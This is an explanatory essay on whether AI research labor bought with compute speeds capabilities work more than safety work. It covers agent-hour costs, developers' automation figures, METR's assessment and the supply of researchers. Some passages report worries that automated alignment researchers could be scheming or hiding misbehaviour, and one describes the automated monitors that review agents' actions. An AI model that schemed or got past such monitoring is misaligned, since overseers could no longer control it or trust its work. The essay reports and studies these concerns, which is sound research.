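# Compute Budgets and AI Research Labor: Does AI Assistance Favor Capabilities over Safety?

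## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of AI research. They write code, generate training data, and help run and analyze experiments. A company can get more of this work by using more computing power to run more copies of a system. This worries some people who study the dangers of advanced AI, because they believe AI companies put far more computing power into making systems more capable than into making them safe. If so, AI assistance will help capabilities research more than safety research, and AI systems will grow powerful faster than people learn to control them.

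The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes AI tools as a routine part of AI development, where they write training code, design hardware and produce synthetic data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it delegates a growing share of its development work to AI systems. It thinks that this trend, "given enough compute", points to a system that could design and develop its own successor, though it adds that it has not reached that stage and that reaching it is not inevitable. An AI system that can do research still needs chips to run on, so the amount of research it does depends on how many chips its owner gives it.

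### Terms

AI researchers use "compute" to mean computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, defines it as specialized chips together with the data centers and electricity that run them. People measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or dollars spent.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It can use its compute to serve customers, to do capabilities research or to do safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a formal model of the pace of development, writes this choice as

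i + x + s = 1

where i is the fraction of compute that serves customers, x the fraction that goes to capabilities research and s the fraction that goes to safety research. Since the fractions add up to one, any extra compute for safety has to come out of customer service or capabilities research. The letter s is a safety share, meaning the fraction of some resource that goes to safety research. Human researchers and AI labor have safety shares too, and nothing forces these to equal the safety share of compute.

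AI research uses compute in two ways. Inference compute runs trained models, whether they are answering customers or doing research. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas by training or evaluating models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan toward goals and act on its surroundings over many steps with little or no human oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. An agent uses inference compute at all four stages, and running the experiments also uses experiment compute. Experiment compute could turn out to be what limits progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI that speeds up its own development,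 raises the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to research labor. In that case, adding researchers, whether human or AI, achieves little unless they can also run more experiments.

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research is meant to make them behave as intended and to reduce the harm they can do. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety research includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), testing and evaluation, and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). The Singapore Consensus defines alignment similarly but notes that the current emphasis tends to be more on behavior than on goals and values. Chan and colleagues count capabilities, safety and security work as AI research and development, so by their definition automating research can speed up any of them.

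AI labor is research work that AI systems do, measured in the human hours it would replace. If an agent takes one hour to finish a job that would take an engineer sixteen, it has supplied sixteen hours of AI labor. The measure doesn't account for quality, so a thousand hours of routine debugging count the same as a thousand hours of original thought.

### The argument in numbered steps

1. Compute buys research labor. A developer with a capable model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, so money spent on chips becomes research hours.
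2. Exceptional human talent cannot be bought in bulk. Doubling the salary budget does not double the number of outstanding researchers.
3. Capabilities efforts have far more compute than safety efforts.
4. More research labor means faster progress, and the gain is about equal in capabilities research and safety research.
5. Therefore AI assistance speeds up capabilities research more than safety research.

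The premise about talent explains why anyone expects AI to change the balance. Suppose a rich capabilities group and a poor safety group both depend on a handful of outstanding people. The rich group can offer higher salaries, but it cannot find fifty more such people at any price, so its lead in research is smaller than its lead in money. Once AI can do the work, the rich group can turn its whole budget into research by buying chips, and the scarcity of talent no longer protects the poor group.

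The step to the conclusion needs some care, because "more" has two meanings. Let H be the human labor in a field and A the AI labor that the field's compute buys, both in hours. Suppose that the rate of progress rises with total labor raised to some power λ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a parameter of this kind: when λ is below one, researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, so that doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. AI assistance then multiplies the field's rate of progress by

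(1 + A/H)^λ

If λ is the same in both fields, which is one way to state the premise about equal gains, the field with more AI labor per human researcher speeds up more. Having more AI labor in total is not enough for a field to speed up more.

Suppose a capabilities field has 100 human researchers and buys AI labor equivalent to another 900, while a safety field has 10 human researchers and buys the equivalent of another 10. Labor grows tenfold in capabilities but only doubles in safety, so AI assistance tilts research toward capabilities. If the safety field instead buys the equivalent of 90 more researchers, labor grows tenfold in both fields. The ratio between them stays at 10 to 1, even though the absolute gap widens from 90 researchers to the equivalent of 900.

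The ratio of the two rates of progress determines how much safety work exists by the time capabilities reach a given level. If both rates rise by the same factor, a dangerous system arrives sooner, but with the same amount of safety research finished. (The earlier arrival is still a loss because, as Chan and colleagues point out, laws, institutions and workers adapt on timescales that may not shorten along with AI research.) So the premise about compute has to mean that capabilities efforts have more compute per human researcher, which is a stronger claim than that they have more compute in total.

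People who accept the argument often conclude that if compute sets the pace, some should be set aside for safety, through a company's pledge, a legal rule or an outside grant. Such dedicated safety compute would directly raise safety's side of the ratio. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a conditional version. It would specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks, set thresholds for them, and give developers that pass a threshold incentives to move resources elsewhere. The permitted uses include research that makes further automation safer and the spread of existing AI into new applications, so the proposal would slow the risky work without necessarily sending all the freed compute to safety.

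### Where the question arises

The comparison between capabilities and safety comes up in proposals to get more or better minds working on alignment. One proposal is human intelligence amplification (HIA), which means raising people's intelligence, most plausibly through genetic selection before birth. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) defends it as a way to reduce existential risk from AI. The post argues that nobody knows how to build a highly capable AI that shares human aims because nobody has had the right ideas, and that smarter people have better ideas. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, with the hope that very intelligent people would solve alignment. One objection is that many of the new geniuses would work on capabilities. *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects reasons for thinking so, though the writer warns that they do not believe all of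 them. One is that money and status draw people toward large capabilities projects. Another is that alignment work is harder to divide among many people and gains mainly from a few extremely intelligent ones, whereas capabilities research also gains from a larger number of fairly intelligent ones. AI assistants raise the same question of whether they would help safety more than capabilities. The numbered argument is pessimistic about this, since AI labor is available in large quantities and the owners of compute decide what it works on.

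### Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research

The opposing hope is that people can use AI labor to work on safety itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a detailed case for this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Like the pessimists, he worries that AI labor may speed up capabilities research enormously, as better systems build still better ones. If safety work still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few, he expects them to run out of time unless the problem is easy or the world holds back development. Automated alignment researchers could work as fast as automated capabilities researchers.

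He then argues that automating alignment research is a more sensible target than solving the whole problem directly. His milestone is an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP", borrowing "minimum viable product" from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Building the MVP is no harder than building a safe superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), because a safe superintelligence would itself count as an MVP. So if humans could do all the alignment research for a safe superintelligence themselves, they could also build the MVP. But they might be able to build the MVP and still need its help to make a superintelligence safe. Carlsmith also thinks the MVP route is probably faster, and he observes that on the capabilities side everyone assumes gradual automation rather than humans building superintelligence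 by hand.

Enhanced human researchers are his fallback if an alignment MVP is impossible, or if even a good one cannot finish the job. Their one real advantage is that they might have human values by default. But he expects most enhancement methods to take a long time to develop, and the resulting people would still think at biological speed and could not be copied. The only exception he knows of is whole brain emulation, which would run a working model of a person's brain on a computer, and he would not rely on that either.

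Much of the essay is about how the plan could fail. Humans may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, and the AI systems may be scheming, meaning that they seek power for themselves while appearing to cooperate. Carlsmith's answer is mostly to start with the kind of alignment research that people can check by experiment, which he is most hopeful about automating, and then use large amounts of it to find ways of checking the rest.

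His last group of failures concerns resources, which are also the subject of the numbered argument. Developers could have AI systems fully capable of alignment research and still put too little compute, money, staff time or leadership attention into using them. Some of the work could itself take a lot of compute. If ordinary training produced schemers, researchers might have to train many models in different ways to find a method that does not, and he expects the compute needed for such experiments to grow quickly. Alignment is also a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on, and somebody has to do the tedious job of fitting AI tools to it. Carlsmith calls these practical failures extremely serious, and his only answer is that people have to make the investment and find the time, which includes holding back capabilities. He and the pessimists agree that developers can turn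 compute into research labor. His case shows what that labor could do for alignment if developers assigned it there, whereas the numbered argument is about where they will actually assign it.

### Which premises are empirical

Three of the four premises are mainly empirical. Researchers can measure whether compute can provide research labor, and how much, for instance by comparing teams of humans, teams of AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks, as Chan and colleagues recommend. Whether developers can hire exceptional researchers in large numbers is a question in labor economics, about how far the supply of such people grows when pay rises. How much compute each side has is a matter of accounting, but outsiders can do only part of it because developers treat much of the information as commercially sensitive. The accounting also depends on what counts as safety. Carlsmith notes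 that scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone, is central to capabilities research too. A developer could therefore count the same project as either safety or capabilities.

The premise that extra labor speeds both fields about equally is the conceptual one. Testing it requires a common measure of progress, which may not exist. Capabilities research has plenty of numbers to improve, such as a model's error in predicting text. Some alignment work does too, but Carlsmith describes another part, including threat analysis and overall strategy, where people have no test to run and can only think and argue. A reader's comment on his essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum, argues that revenue or chip production can ultimately show whether capabilities research is succeeding, and that researchers can try again after a failure there, while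 alignment depends on fallible human judgment. The commenter infers that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. A rough counterargument is that if capabilities research needs bigger experiments, a shortage of compute for experiments would reduce the effect of extra labor there first.

Chan and colleagues treat the question as open. They suspect that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehavior, and they want developers to start collecting evidence. The easiest measures they propose are evaluations that compare AI performance on safety and capabilities tasks, and surveys in which researchers on safety teams and other teams estimate how much faster AI has made them.

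## How compute buys research labor

The argument assumes that compute buys research labor. People can now roughly price an hour of an agent's time, but it is much harder to say how much research the agent does in that hour.

### From money to agent-hours

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Each token costs a roughly fixed number of arithmetic operations, and larger models need more operations per token. An agent works by writing a command or some code, reading what comes back and writing again, so its work comes down to tokens too. The number of agents that a group of chips can run at once is

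N = U / (c × v)

where U is the usable compute in operations per second, c is the number of operations per token and v is the number of tokens per second that each agent reads and writes. U is well below the chips' advertised speed, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory.

Suppose a developer sets aside 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and gets a tenth of that in practice. Then U is 10^18 operations a second. If the model needs 10^12 operations per token and each agent handles 50 tokens a second, one agent uses 5 × 10^13 operations a second, so the chips can run 20,000 agents. These inputs are all assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Doubling the chips would double the number of agents, and using a model that needs five times as much compute per token would cut it to a fifth.

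Outsiders rarely know U or c, so it is easier for them to work from a price:

agent-hours = budget / cost per agent-hour

The cost per agent-hour covers the chips and the electricity. An outside buyer also pays the seller's profit, so a developer running its own model on its own chips should pay less than a university lab for the same hour.

At an assumed price of $20 per agent-hour, a budget of $10 million buys 500,000 agent-hours, or 250 person-years of 2,000 hours each. A real price from 2026 is close to this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* mentions agents that worked for 800 hours on about $18,000 of compute, which is $22.50 an hour. At that price, $10 million buys about 444,000 agent-hours, or 222 person-years. About 51 agents working around the clock could put in those hours within a year. The $18,000 may include compute for the agents' experiments,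 in which case the agents alone cost less. It also comes from a single project, and other kinds of research could cost much more or much less.

### From agent-hours to finished work

An agent-hour can replace many human hours or none. Some runs fail, and people have to check the rest. With these corrections, the AI labor that a budget buys is

A = B × q × e / (p + h × w)

where B is the budget, p the price of an agent-hour, h the hours of human checking that each agent-hour needs and w the cost of an hour of a checker's time. The fraction of agent-hours that end in usable work is q, and e is the number of human hours that a usable agent-hour replaces.

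If each agent-hour needs three minutes of checking by someone who costs $150 an hour, checking adds $7.50 to the $22.50 price, and the $10 million buys about 333,000 agent-hours at $30 each. If half of those hours end in usable work and each usable hour replaces one human hour, the budget buys about 83 person-years, roughly a third of the first estimate. The checking takes a little over eight person-years of human time. If each usable agent-hour instead replaces sixteen human hours, the same budget buys about 1,330 person-years. The result depends mostly on q and e, the numbers people know least about.

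According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of compute and the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The original researchers then judged whether the agents' work was good enough to publish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents did all of the engineering but that the original researchers rejected both results. In this test, q was zero for publishable papers but much higher for working code. Two projects are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that q depends heavily on the kind of work the buyer wants.

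Checking becomes a bottleneck when agents produce a lot. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If AI makes a fraction f of a project s times faster, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

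1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If writing code takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project gets about 2.2 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the project would get only 2.5 times faster, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

The last correction is for tasks that the model cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI research as a large set of different tasks and separates two ways in which AI can improve. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of inference compute. The paper's formula for a developer's total research capacity R is

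R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do, L is the number of human researchers and X is the AI labor, in units of one human researcher. The elasticity of substitution, σ, says how easily work on one task can replace work on another. The paper sets it at 0.61. Because this is below one, extra work on some tasks makes up only partly for too little work on others. The formula holds until AI can do a share X/(L+X) of the tasks. Beyond that point humans and AI can both work wherever they are needed, and R is simply L + X.

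Suppose a developer has 100 human researchers. The formula gives these research capacities, again in units of one human researcher:

| Share of tasks AI can do | With AI labor worth 250 researchers | With AI labor worth 2,500 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 182 | 202 |
| 50% | 296 | 490 |
| 75% | 350 | 1,427 |

If AI can do only a quarter of research tasks, ten times as much AI labor raises research capacity by about 11%. If it can do three quarters, the same increase raises capacity about fourfold. A large compute budget therefore adds much more research capacity for a developer whose models can do most research tasks. The formula assumes that the developer assigns people and agents to tasks perfectly, and it leaves out experiment compute, which could limit research further.

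### More copies or a better model

A developer with a fixed amount of inference compute can run many copies of a small model or fewer copies of a larger, more capable one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the choice with the formula

effective AI labor = C^γ × K

where K is the inference compute that goes to research, C is the model's capability and γ (gamma) says how much capability is worth compared with quantity. Doubling K doubles the effective labor, since it doubles the number of copies.

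The meaning of γ depends on how one measures C. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI works out from a model's results on many benchmarks. They set C equal to e^ECI, where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, so the formula becomes

effective AI labor = e^(γ × ECI) × K

Their estimate of γ is about 0.15 to 0.3. One more ECI point is therefore worth the same as running 16% to 35% more copies, and ten more points are worth the same as running 4.5 to 20 times as many copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. By this formula, one copy of Opus 4.8 does the work of 11 to 120 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This wide range comes entirely from the uncertainty in γ.

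The formula gives a rule for choosing between models. If the better model costs P times as much to run and scores D points higher, it is the better buy when

D > ln(P) / γ

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the economics writer Benjamin Todd cites evidence that Mythos, a large Anthropic model, costs about five times more, which suggests it is about five times larger. To justify a fivefold price, a model must score about 5.4 points higher if γ is 0.3, or 10.7 points higher if γ is 0.15. If it is only two or three points better, the developer should run more copies of the cheaper model.

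Cunningham and colleagues warn that their estimate of γ is out of date. They derive it from a 2023 study of how much extra inference compute can make up for less training compute. The calculation also combines results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. The formula covers only effective AI labor, so they multiply γ by the share of research spending that goes to inference to find what one more ECI point adds to a developer's total research effort. If that share were 10%, one more point would add 1.5% to 3%, but they found no public data on the actual share.

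The formula's shape is also a problem because it implies that enough copies of a weak model can replace any strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the same idea for people, finding it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a weak model cannot do a task at all, a thousand copies of it probably can't either. A better model is also preferable when people can't easily pick the one good answer out of a thousand bad ones, and when many copies of the same model would keep trying the same ideas. More copies are preferable for work that divides into independent pieces with results that are easy to check, such as running one test with hundreds of different settings.

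### Why token prices and task prices disagree

Whether the price of AI labor has risen or fallen depends on what one counts. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls to a third, or even a tenth, of its previous level each year. These figures describe training, and the cost of running a model of fixed ability need not fall at the same rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same body of work to estimate how fast AI gets cheaper on a fixed set of research tasks. The available estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, and the paper finds that the rate contributes more to its uncertainty about an intelligence explosion than all its other inputs combined.

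But researchers usually want the newest model, and its tokens can cost more than the previous model's, as with the fivefold price of Mythos. A buyer who always uses the most capable model can therefore pay more per token even in a year when last year's level of ability became much cheaper.

Neither of these is the price of a finished task. If a buyer tries again after each failure, and can tell at no cost when an attempt has failed, the average cost of a finished task is

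price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Suppose an old model costs $5 per million tokens, uses two million tokens per attempt and succeeds at a hard task one time in ten. An attempt then costs $10, and a finished task costs $100 on average. A new model costs $25 per million tokens, uses as many tokens and succeeds eight times in ten, so an attempt costs $50 and a finished task $62.50. The token price is five times higher, but the finished task costs over a third less. On an easy task that the old model gets right nine times in ten, the old model finishes for about $11 and the new one for at least $50. These prices are invented, but in general better models lower the cost of hard tasks first, and using them on easy tasks wastes money.

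The number of tokens per attempt changes too. Agents that reason at length use more tokens, so if the token price halves while an agent uses four times as many, each attempt costs twice as much. Agents also reread their earlier work at every step, though sellers usually charge less for text the model has already processed, known as cached input. A list of token prices leaves out most of this. MINT Research describes a dashboard that compares AI providers by average cost, time and output tokens per task, and counts cached input in the cost.

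The tasks that models can complete are also getting longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites measurements of the longest software and research tasks that leading models complete half the time, with length measured as the time a skilled human takes. That length has doubled every four to seven months. A buyer may pay far more per task than a year ago because each task now replaces days of human work instead of an hour. The useful price for the argument about safety and capabilities is the cost per human hour replaced. That cost has very likely fallen, because models now complete tasks they could not complete before at any price, but nobody has published reliable data on it over time for AI research.

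### How much research AI does inside developers

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much of its own research AI does. In September 2026 it introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic rated the work on this scale using internal records, including Slack messages.

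Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90%. Anthropic found no area of the work at AL5, the level at which an AI would, on its own, find a problem, choose a response, build and test a solution, and put it to use.

The company is open about the index's weaknesses. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists among them the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate work that AI produced. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce the index. Comparable figures from several companies would make each one easier to judge. The index measures a share, so it can't show how much research the company does in total. If agents took over a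 quarter of the work and the staff did correspondingly less, the index would rise but research would go no faster. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of spending on AI research, the part that goes to things like compute instead of wages. This would show whether developers are paying for more AI labor.

Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. That is 720,000 agent-hours a day, which would cost about $16 million at the price of $22.50 per agent-hour, though Anthropic's own cost is probably lower. If every agent-hour replaced one human hour, the agents would do the work of about 131,000 full-time people. In a sample week in July, about 12% of the compute behind Anthropic's AI-run research went to safety work.

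That last number doesn't measure useful research, because it assumes that every agent is always busy and every run succeeds. Anthropic's figures also don't include how much of the agents' work people end up using. By those figures, people check very little of the work for signs of danger. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens. A separate system looks at records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 of them a week for further automated review, and humans see about 50 of the most serious cases. Watching for dangerous behavior therefore takes little human time, but the trouble with code review suggests that checking whether a research result is correct takes a lot more.

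In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a human still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express).

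Cunningham and colleagues quote a July statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI did not give the current level, and Cunningham and colleagues think inference is still a small part of research spending compared with salaries and experiment compute.

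All of these numbers come from the companies they describe. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but calls this estimate very uncertain.

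*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. The benchmarks mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like.

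Even so, METR's estimate is a useful check on the companies' other numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains. If the agents supplied the labor of 131,000 people, or if everyone worked 12 times as fast, Anthropic's pace would probably have much more than doubled. Either an agent-hour replaces much less than a human hour of useful research, or something other than labor, such as experiment compute, limits the research. METR's interviews are consistent with the first explanation. Staff said that research mostly advances with AI assisting people and that fully autonomous work contributes little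 so far, though METR saw signs that this would change soon. In a response quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed, writing that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On November 10, 2026, the company announced in a filing with American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the safety document it published a day earlier for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it does not think that model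 meets the threshold, but called this judgment uncertain. Earlier in 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

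## Why exceptional human researchers cannot be bought in bulk

A developer can double its AI labor by running twice as many chips, but to double its number of outstanding researchers it has to find people who mostly have jobs already, and there may not be enough of them. Economists measure how supply responds to price with the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. If a 10% pay rise draws roughly 10% more researchers into a field, the elasticity is about one. If it draws only 1% more, the elasticity is about 0.1, and economists call the supply inelastic.

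### Few people, long training

Forbes Hrvatska's *Velike tehnološke tvrtke žele privući najbolje stručnjake*, drawing on Euronews, reports that perhaps only a few hundred people can build frontier AI systems at scale. In China, a headhunter interviewed for 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* thinks about 200 people can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model. These are guesses, and headhunters have an interest in making talent sound scarce. But the numbers are probably small, because people learn to manage a training run on ten thousand chips by doing it. Only a few companies can spare that many chips for one run, and only a few people in each get to direct it. Universities can teach the mathematics but usually can't offer the experience, so higher pay this year won't produce many more such people next year.

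The skills of several people also don't add up to the skill of one better person. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement 2002) explains the economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory of why the best performers earn so much more than the nearly best. Rosen wrote that a succession of mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". His theory also relies on technologies that let one performer serve a huge market, as the phonograph did for Enrico Caruso. Similarly, ten competent AI researchers may never have the idea that one exceptional researcher has, and once somebody has it, the company can use it in every model it trains.

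An idea that makes training cheaper is therefore worth more to a company that does more training. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) reports that headhunters explain researchers' pay by the compute they can save. Training a frontier model can cost over $100 million, they say, and one researcher who improves the training strategy might save tens of millions of dollars' worth of compute. So the developers with the most compute also have the most reason to outbid others for researchers.

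### What research subsidies do to wages

The best-known evidence that the supply of research labor is inelastic comes from government spending. Most spending on research and development (R&D) goes to salaries, so if the number of scientists hardly changes when the government spends more, much of the extra money must go to higher pay for the same scientists. Goolsbee (1998), *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found in American wage data that federal R&D spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defense. In its account of the study, *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* notes that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defense, got no such raise. This makes it less likely that wages were simply rising for all engineers.

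Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research a subsidy produces may be 30 to 50% too high. If a policy is estimated to raise research by 10%, the true figure would be about 7 or 8%. Most of the measured effect was still extra research, so his result doesn't mean that the supply of scientists is fixed. He also found that subsidies raise costs for employers who don't receive them. When the government bids up the pay of electrical engineers, a computer maker without a government contract has to pay its own engineers more and can afford less research. Safety groups are in a similar position when capabilities developers raise pay.

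Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch tax scheme that pays part of the wages of research staff. When that part grew by 10%, companies' R&D wages rose by about 2%, and by slightly more in the long run. Thomson and Jensen (2010), in *The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment*, describe a study of 17 countries by Wolff and Reinthaler in which government support raised R&D spending by roughly 20% more than it raised R&D employment. Wolff and Reinthaler took the gap as a sign of rising wages, but Thomson and Jensen argue that companies may instead have spent more of the money on equipment, and that the study left out tax incentives, which governments often use in place of grants.

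Thomson and Jensen counted researchers instead of money, so that pay rises would not be mistaken for extra research. The published version of their study, *The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment* (2013), used data from 25 countries and found that employment responded to tax incentives slightly more than spending had in earlier studies. If wages had absorbed much of the money, employment should have responded less. They concluded that there was no evidence that wage inflation had seriously distorted the earlier estimates.

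This is the strongest finding against Goolsbee, but it is weaker evidence about exceptional researchers than about researchers in general. Thomson and Jensen acknowledge that they could not observe the quality of the people hired. A company that responds to a tax break by hiring ten average engineers counts the same as one that hires ten outstanding ones. The supply of top researchers could therefore be inelastic even if the supply of ordinary research staff is quite elastic.

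Economists who have reviewed the evidence tend to distinguish between the short run and the long run. Van Reenen (2021), in *Innovation and human capital policy*, accepts that the supply of researchers could be relatively inelastic for a while, but doubts it is completely fixed, especially when researchers can immigrate. He prefers policies that increase the number of potential inventors, as did Romer (2001) in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*. But Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, judge tax credits and direct funding the most productive policies in the short run, which suggests that they don't think the money mostly goes to higher wages.

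A newer paper, *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025), estimates the elasticity directly. It sorts American patent applications from 1970 to 2019 into 132 research fields and counts how much inventors worked in each. As a stand-in for pay, it uses the value of a field's patents, inferred from how companies' share prices moved when the patent office announced them. When that value rose by 1%, research labor in the field rose by only 0.14% in the same year (0.17% before 1996 and 0.07% afterwards). Over ten years, which gives people time to retrain, the elasticity was higher, between 0.12 and 0.3.

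The patent data end before the recent boom in AI pay, and a patent's value is only a rough guide to what its inventor earns. The elasticity estimates also vary widely between fields, with 2.27 for electronic circuitry and only 0.016 for static stores, a type of computer memory. A few are negative, probably because of measurement error. The general finding that few researchers change fields quickly for money is more trustworthy than any single estimate.

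### From budgets to headcount

The elasticity determines how much of a larger budget turns into people. Let H be the number of researchers a group hires, w the wage and e the supply elasticity. If the number hired rises as the wage to the power e, then

H = a × w^e

where a is a constant. The group's salary budget is B = w × H. Rearranging the first equation gives w = (H/a)^(1/e), and putting this into the budget gives

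B = H × (H/a)^(1/e)

The right-hand side grows as H to the power (1+e)/e, so H grows as B to the power e/(1+e).

With e = 0.5, the power is one third, so a group with 100 times the budget hires 100^(1/3), or about 4.6, times as many people and pays each about 21.5 times as much. If the price of AI labor is fixed, the same group can buy 100 times as much of it. The table shows the effect of a hundredfold larger salary budget at other elasticities, starting with the recent patent estimate of 0.07.

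| Supply elasticity | Researchers hired | Pay per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.4 times as many | 74 times as much |
| 0.14 | 1.8 times | 57 times |
| 0.3 | 2.9 times | 35 times |
| 0.5 | 4.6 times | 21.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 21.5 times | 4.6 times |

The cost rises so fast because a higher wage goes to every researcher. If a group has to pay all its researchers the same wage w, hiring one more costs w × (1 + 1/e), which is three times the wage when e is 0.5. Real companies negotiate pay individually, and one that could pay each researcher just enough to join would spend less. But its total cost would still grow as H^((1+e)/e), so at e = 0.5 a hundredfold larger budget would still hire 4.6 times as many people.

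The derivation also shows that a group with a larger budget has more compute per human researcher, which is the version of the compute premise the argument needs. Suppose two groups spend the same fraction of their money on compute and one has 100 times the other's budget. With e = 0.5, the richer group has 100 times the AI labor but only 4.6 times the researchers, so it has about 21.5 times as much AI labor per researcher.

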